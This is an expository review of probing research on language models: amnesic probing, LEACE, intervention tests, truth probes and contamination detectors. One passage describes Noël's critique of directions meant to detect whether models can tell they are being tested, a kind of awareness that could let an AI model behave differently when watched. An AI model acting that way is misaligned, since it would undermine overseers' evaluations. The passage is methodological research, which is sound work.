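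The experiment shows that changes along the directions the probe found affect the model's later processing. If the probe had found these directions only by chance in a high-dimensional space, changes along them should not have improved the choice of verb. But the intervention supplies the correct answer, so the experiment shows that the model can use number information in this form, not how much it relied on that information before the intervention.

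### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, took the opposite approach and deleted the property. If BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, it should predict worse without them. To delete what a linear probe reads along a direction w of length 1, one subtracts the part of the representation that lies along it:

h' = h − (h · w)w

Suppose a word's representation h has two dimensions, w = (0.6, 0.8), and the probe labels the word a noun when h · w is positive and a verb when it is negative. A noun at (2, 1) has h · w = 2, and a verb at (−0.4, −2.2) has h · w = −2. Subtracting 2w from the first and −2w from the second moves both to (0.8, −0.6), where no probe can distinguish them.

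Real representations have hundreds of dimensions, and after one direction is removed, a new probe can usually find the property along another. Elazar and colleagues therefore train a probe, project out its directions, train another on what remains, and continue until a new probe beats guessing the majority class by at most one point. This is called iterative nullspace projection. A probe for K classes has K weight vectors, so each round can remove up to K directions.

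Removing so many directions could damage any network, whatever they encode. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions. The table gives their results for BERT's last layer when the input includes the word to be predicted. With nothing removed, BERT predicts about 94% of the words correctly.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
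|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity type | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes identified the boundaries of phrases with over 80% accuracy, yet removing this information slightly improved word prediction. Elazar and colleagues conclude that a high probing score does not mean that the network uses the property. They also report almost no correlation between probing accuracy and the effect of removing a property. This evidence is weak because it covers only six properties. The accuracies are also hard to compare, because always guessing the most common class gives 86% accuracy for named entities but 11% for grammatical relations.

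In a further control, they gave the network the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. Word prediction recovered completely when the labels were 12 part-of-speech tags. With grammatical relations as the labels, it reached only 73.8%, so the removal had destroyed other information too. Little can survive this removal, which takes up to 738 directions out of BERT's 768-dimensional vectors.

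Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties with methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the difference between the average vector of that class and the average of all the others. LEACE, a related method, provably removes all linear information about the property. For grammatical relations, mean projection removed 41 directions, compared with 779 in their rerun of the original method.

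| Word prediction after removal | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, rerun | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| Same number of random directions | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| Same number of random directions | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |

In the rerun, removing random directions hurt performance more than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties, so the original method gives no evidence that BERT uses those two. The newer methods do give such evidence, but the effects are much smaller. Removing grammatical relations lowers performance by 7 to 15 points, whereas Elazar and colleagues had reported a drop of 87. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report single runs, though they say repeated runs gave similar results.

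### Do the two interventions conflict?

The conclusions of Elazar and colleagues are compatible with those of Giulianelli and colleagues, although Belinkov presents them as contrary. Giulianelli and colleagues found that a model uses one property, and they chose a test that depends on it. Elazar and colleagues found that models do not use every property a probe can detect, but concluded that BERT does use four of the six they studied. The two studies also used different interventions. The first pushed a state towards the correct answer, which tests whether the network responds to the property, and the second deleted the property, which tests whether the network can perform without it.

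Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, remove a property by retraining the network. They continue BERT's training with an adversarial objective that makes it forget one concept, such as gender, and a second objective that preserves chosen concepts correlated with it. They estimate the concept's effect as the difference between a classifier's predictions with the original representations and with the altered ones. They checked these estimates against the true effect on datasets of matched texts that differ only in the concept, and Belinkov reports that the estimates were accurate. The method suits questions about what drives a classifier's decisions, but it is less suited to studying the original BERT because the retraining changes the encoder.

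### When removal changes nothing

The result on phrase boundaries covers only the last layer, with the word itself in the input, so it doesn't rule out that BERT uses them. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word, so that BERT had to predict it from context, removing phrase-boundary information from the last layer lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, slightly more than removing random directions did. Removing it from the middle layers had a larger effect, so BERT may have finished using this information before the last layer.

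A null result can also mean that the removal failed. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) examines the common shortcut of projecting out only the direction that a probe found. Suppose that a network stores a binary property y twice, so that h = (y, y), and that the probe reads the first coordinate. Projecting that coordinate out leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one reads y from the second coordinate without loss. If the rest of the network reads the second coordinate, its output does not change, although it depends entirely on y. If it reads the first, its output collapses, although y is still available. Neither outcome shows whether the network needs y.

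Jiang found this pattern in small networks trained to track a running state, such as whether a string so far contains an odd number of ones. After Jiang removed one direction, new probes nearly always matched the original accuracy. On the odd-or-even task and a similar one with permutations, removing one direction lowered the networks' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%, which suggested that they hardly used the state. Removing directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing, lowered above-chance accuracy by 78 to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, compared with at most 4% for random directions. In many runs the probes were still above chance when Jiang stopped at 100 directions, so full removal might have reduced the networks' accuracy even more.

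Training a new probe after the removal is an easy check, but it only detects information that this kind of probe can read. Iterative projection with linear probes leaves nonlinear information in place. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information (12 tags) from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words unmasked, probes on the later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal, because those layers had made the property linearly readable again.

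Even completely removing a property from one place in a network may not change the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this as overdetermination, where several pathways are each sufficient to produce the same behaviour. In "These dogs bark", a network could get the plural from either "these" or "dogs". If a researcher deletes number from the vector for "dogs", the network may still produce "bark" because of "these", even if it normally uses both. The paper cites work by McGrath and colleagues (2023) on such compensation, which they named the hydra effect, and recommends more targeted interventions. In this example, a researcher would delete number from each word separately and then from both.

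If removing information from a layer doesn't change the network's performance on a task, this suggests only that the network can do the task without that information in that layer, not that it normally doesn't use it. Even this narrower conclusion requires checking that the removal worked.

### Datasets and the choice of properties

Interventions do not solve the last two problems in Belinkov's article. One is that researchers want to know about tasks but can only train and test on datasets. Inference in general requires tense, since "She left" does not entail "She will leave", but MultiNLI may not require it, and a network trained on MultiNLI learns only what helps with its sentence pairs. Ravichander and colleagues built an extreme case with their artificial strings. The task was to compare first letters, but in one version they inserted a c into both strings whenever the premise entailed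 the hypothesis, so a network could get every answer right just by looking for the c. An intervention could correctly show that the network uses the c, but this would reveal a quirk of the dataset, not what the task requires.

The other problem is that researchers must choose the property in advance. Belinkov warns that this can also bias conclusions, because they pick properties they already think are relevant to the task. Amnesic probing has the same limit, because it needs labels for whatever it removes. It also removes anything that lets a linear probe predict those labels, including features that merely correlate with them, so Elazar and colleagues caution against strong causal readings. CausaLM can protect correlated concepts, but only those the researcher has thought to list.

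## How far later research has followed the advice

Belinkov ends the 2022 article with advice on designing a probing experiment:

- Define the original task, dataset and model, and the probing task, dataset and classifier.
- Set a lower and an upper bound for the score.
- Add a control: a control task for a property of words, or a control dataset for a property of sentences.
- Measure the probe's complexity if the question is how easily a property can be extracted.
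- Report the trade-off between accuracy and complexity when designing a new probe.
- Intervene on the representations if the question is whether the original model uses the property.
- Where possible, use a probe without trained parameters.

Belinkov does not expect every study to do all of this. Several items are needed only for certain claims, so a researcher who says only that tense is easier to extract from one layer than another does not need an intervention. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) are stricter. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the mechanisms inside neural networks, they want researchers to evaluate any method for studying these mechanisms, including probing, for faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and intelligibility to people, and to report all five. They concede that this could require too many resources for large studies.

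### Controls for words and for sentences

The advice on controls is easiest to follow for properties of words. In *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, Aduah and Meyer (2025) probed seven language models for parts of speech in six languages, including Swahili, Igbo and isiXhosa. They built a control task like Hewitt and Liang's and reported selectivity, which was positive in every layer for every language except Igbo. They link the Igbo result to the scarcity of related languages in the models' training data. Their general conclusion that the scores reflect information in the models rather than memorisation by the probe is therefore weaker for Igbo.

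Aduah and Meyer used other baselines for their two remaining tasks. For identifying the names of people and places, they compared each model with a copy that had random weights, because names can span several words and it is not obvious how to assign random labels to them. For classifying news articles by topic, they compared the models with an untrained recurrent network.

Neither baseline is the control dataset that Belinkov recommends for sentences. A control dataset requires retraining the original model, which Ravichander and colleagues could do because their encoders needed little data. For a large language model, researchers would have to filter the pretraining corpus and repeat the pretraining, which few could afford. Recent studies of large models have adapted the idea of a control task instead.

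### Chain-of-thought states

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied the reasoning steps that a language model writes before its answer. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 reasoning tasks and recorded the hidden state at every word or word fragment of the reasoning. They then inserted each state into a second run, in which the same model answered the same question without reasoning. They labelled the state "recovering" if the second run now gave the correct answer and "failed" if it did not. They trained linear probes to predict this label from the state.

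The probes reached an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen recovering state higher than a randomly chosen failed one, so chance is 0.5. But early states recover the answer more often than late ones, so a probe could beat chance just by detecting how far along the reasoning a state is. As a control, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but assigns the labels to questions at random. Control probes scored only 0.55 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen, which leaves a mean selectivity of 0.284 and 0.263.

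Position therefore explains little of the result. Selectivity was positive for all 50 probes, but only 0.042 for Qwen on questions about causal judgement, where the probe was close to chance. In another control, every state at a position received the same random label, and selectivity was again positive on average. Neither control tests whether a probe relies on which word a state belongs to, the shortcut Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to detect.

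Mehrafarin and Konstas also intervened on the models' hidden states. For each question, they averaged the recovering states, subtracted half the average of the failed states, and rotated the last hidden state of the direct prompt to point in the resulting direction. Accuracy rose from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen. When the models wrote out their reasoning, accuracy was 69% for Llama and 77% for Qwen.

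These gains are limited evidence about the probes. Mehrafarin and Konstas did not use the probes' weights for the intervention, because the weights pointed in a rather different direction from the difference between the two averages. They had also selected the recovering states because inserting them produces the correct answer, so the selection itself accounts for some of the success. The experiment shows that these states can lead a model to the answer, but not that the model normally uses the information the probe detects.

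### Judgements of responsibility and blame

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested the directions its probes learned. Psychologists have found that people judge responsibility and blame by factors such as whether someone acted intentionally, acted freely, foresaw the outcome, could have prevented it, or had a duty to prevent it. Yu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict these five factors from the hidden states of five language models given short stories about harmful events.

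They compared the probes with three controls. Probes with shuffled labels stayed near chance. Probes that received only a random 64-number compression of each hidden state generally did worse than the originals. A lexical control predicted the factors from the story's words, weighted by how distinctive each word is, without using the language model. The original probes beat this control in most layers of the three larger models, but not consistently in the two smaller ones. Where they did not, the story's wording is enough to explain their scores.

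For the intervention, they took each probe's direction, removed what it shared with the directions for the other factors, and moved the hidden state along what remained. They then checked whether the model's judgement shifted as psychological theory predicts, for example towards more blame when they strengthened intention. To pass, the shift had to be larger than with no change, with a random direction, and with the direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels. At about 60% depth, 33 of 50 combinations of model, factor and type of judgement passed, compared with only six at 20% depth.

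Intention and obligation passed in all five models at both 60% and 80% depth. The person's ability to prevent the outcome passed least often, although probes could usually predict it above chance from the middle and later layers. This fits Elazar and colleagues' finding that a network need not use everything a probe can detect. Of these recent studies, this one most closely follows Belinkov's advice on claims about what a network uses.

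### Probes for truth

A probe can pass an intervention test and still predict poorly. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) evaluated probes meant to tell true statements from false ones, in 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They tested whether a probe works on new statements of the kind it was trained on (correlation) and on other subjects (generalisation), and whether moving the model's state along the probe's direction changes the output (manipulation).

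Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested probes on data that included statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." No model can have learned whether such a statement is true, but common probes often confidently classified these statements as true or false. The probes also transferred poorly between subjects, for instance from cities to medicines. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad designed a new probe with a third class for statements that are neither true nor false. It handled the invented statements better and transferred better between subjects. The comparison somewhat favours the new probe, because the older ones were trained only on true and false statements.

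The intervention test measured how much the probability of the correct ending changed relative to a random ending of the same length. The standardised effect was 0.439 for the new probe and 0.155 for a simple probe based on the difference between the average true and average false statement. TTPD, an older probe, came close to the new one at 0.411 even though it generalised poorly, so an intervention cannot replace a test on new data.

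### A field without controls

These studies were careful, but they do not show how common such care is. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, argues that research on whether language models can tell that they are being tested lacks the discipline of the probing literature. Researchers in this area average a model's activations over prompts that announce a test, do the same for prompts that resemble ordinary use, and take the difference as a direction. They score the direction by how well it separates other test prompts from ordinary ones, then compare scores across models to find out whether larger models are more aware of being tested.

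Noël wrote six phrasings that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the pair, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Two published studies had disagreed about whether the score rises or falls with model size, and both results lie within this range. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores.

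Noël then adapted the control task to this method. One of the published studies had built its direction from pairs of prompts, and Noël randomly swapped which prompt in each pair counted as the positive example. The resulting directions contain no information about testing, yet they reached 70 to 116% of the published scores, partly because the two kinds of prompt in the scoring data look different. A classifier that only counted words separated them almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.993.

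The variance estimate comes from four models of one family. In two other families, the models' share of the variance was also small, but the figures differed. One published finding, that scores rise with model size (Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025), held after the only correction Noël could apply to it, with the correlation falling from 0.60 to 0.56. Noël criticizes how researchers measure awareness of testing and does not settle whether models have it.

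In Belinkov's notation, the contrasting prompts are part of the probing dataset D_P. The 2022 article noted that researchers had not studied the effect of this dataset well, and Noël's experiment shows that it can be large. Subtracting two averages is also close to the probes without trained parameters that Belinkov recommends. It avoids a powerful probe memorising its training data, but the resulting direction still needs a control.

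### What later papers cite the article for

Barez and colleagues cite Belinkov for the point that high probe accuracy does not imply causal relevance, which accurately summarizes the article's discussion of correlation and causation. Mehrafarin and Konstas cite the article, together with Hewitt and Liang, for the claim that linear probes are simple enough to read what a state encodes without learning the task themselves. This goes further than the article, which reports that some researchers prefer linear probes and that they tend to be more selective, but also presents the case for complex ones. Hewitt and Liang's results also weaken the claim, because even their linear probe learned most of their random tags.

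In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) credits Belinkov with the views that probe accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control and that a negative result is weak evidence of absence. The first is a fair summary of the article's section on comparisons and controls, but the second isn't in the article. Belinkov reports that other researchers take a low score to mean that a property is absent or unusable, and quotes two examples, but never says how strong that evidence is. The view is sensible, and a reader could infer it from the discussion of which probe to use. Barez and colleagues state more directly that low accuracy suggests either that the information is absent or that the probe is not expressive enough.

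### Influence on the wider field

Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, measured the influence of research on interpretability and analysis, the area of NLP that includes probing. They built a citation graph of 185,384 papers, starting from those published at two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, and surveyed 138 researchers and practitioners. Most citations to papers in this area came from outside it. Respondents named 29 papers more than once as influences on their own work, and probing appears in about seven of these (24%).

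When Mosbach and colleagues asked what was missing from the area, 10% of the answers mentioned a lack of agreement on reliable methods. Belinkov and Glass had already raised this concern in 2019. The sample may not represent the field, since 41% of respondents were PhD students and Mosbach and colleagues recruited partly through their own networks. The figures also describe the whole area, not the effect of Belinkov's two surveys, and someone can be influenced by a probing paper without running a control task.

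### Improving models and detecting problems

Belinkov wrote in 2022 that few probing experiments had led to better models. One exception was in question answering. Probing and other methods had suggested that the lower layers of language models deal with local features of a text and the higher layers with global ones. To make a model faster, Cao and colleagues (2020) therefore had its lower layers process the question and the passage separately and only its higher layers combine them.

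The later evidence is mixed. Mosbach and colleagues found that over 33% of the papers outside interpretability that drew heavily on the ten most-cited interpretability papers proposed new methods. But 28 of the 50 most-cited papers outside interpretability were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper. The large gains of Mehrafarin and Konstas are not yet a practical improvement, because finding the direction for a question requires knowing its correct answer. When they trained a model to predict the direction from the question alone, accuracy stayed the same as with the direct prompt.

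Probes can also be useful as detectors, even if they don't improve a model. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad and colleagues, 2025), with Belinkov as last author, examines how language models represent their own false statements. Mehrafarin and Konstas cite it for the finding that a probe may reveal the correct answer while the model is writing a wrong one. To flag likely errors, a correlation is enough, provided that it holds on the new questions where people use the detector. Whether the model uses the same information matters less. TTPD would make a poor detector of falsehoods even though its direction affects what models write.

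Braun describes a detector that did not meet this requirement. Liu and colleagues had trained a probe to recognise texts from a model's training data. Such a probe could reveal whether the model had seen a benchmark's questions in advance. It reached an AUROC of about 0.70 on a standard test set. But the texts from the training data in that set were older than the others, and other researchers had shown that a classifier could separate the two groups by topic and style without using the model. When both groups came from the same dataset, the probe's AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.54.

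Braun designed a replacement method that compares the probe's accuracy across layers with a control baseline from texts that differ on the surface but not in whether the model has seen them. The study's only significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 when Braun accounted for uncertainty in the baseline. With that correction, the method detected no contamination, even in models deliberately trained on benchmark questions.
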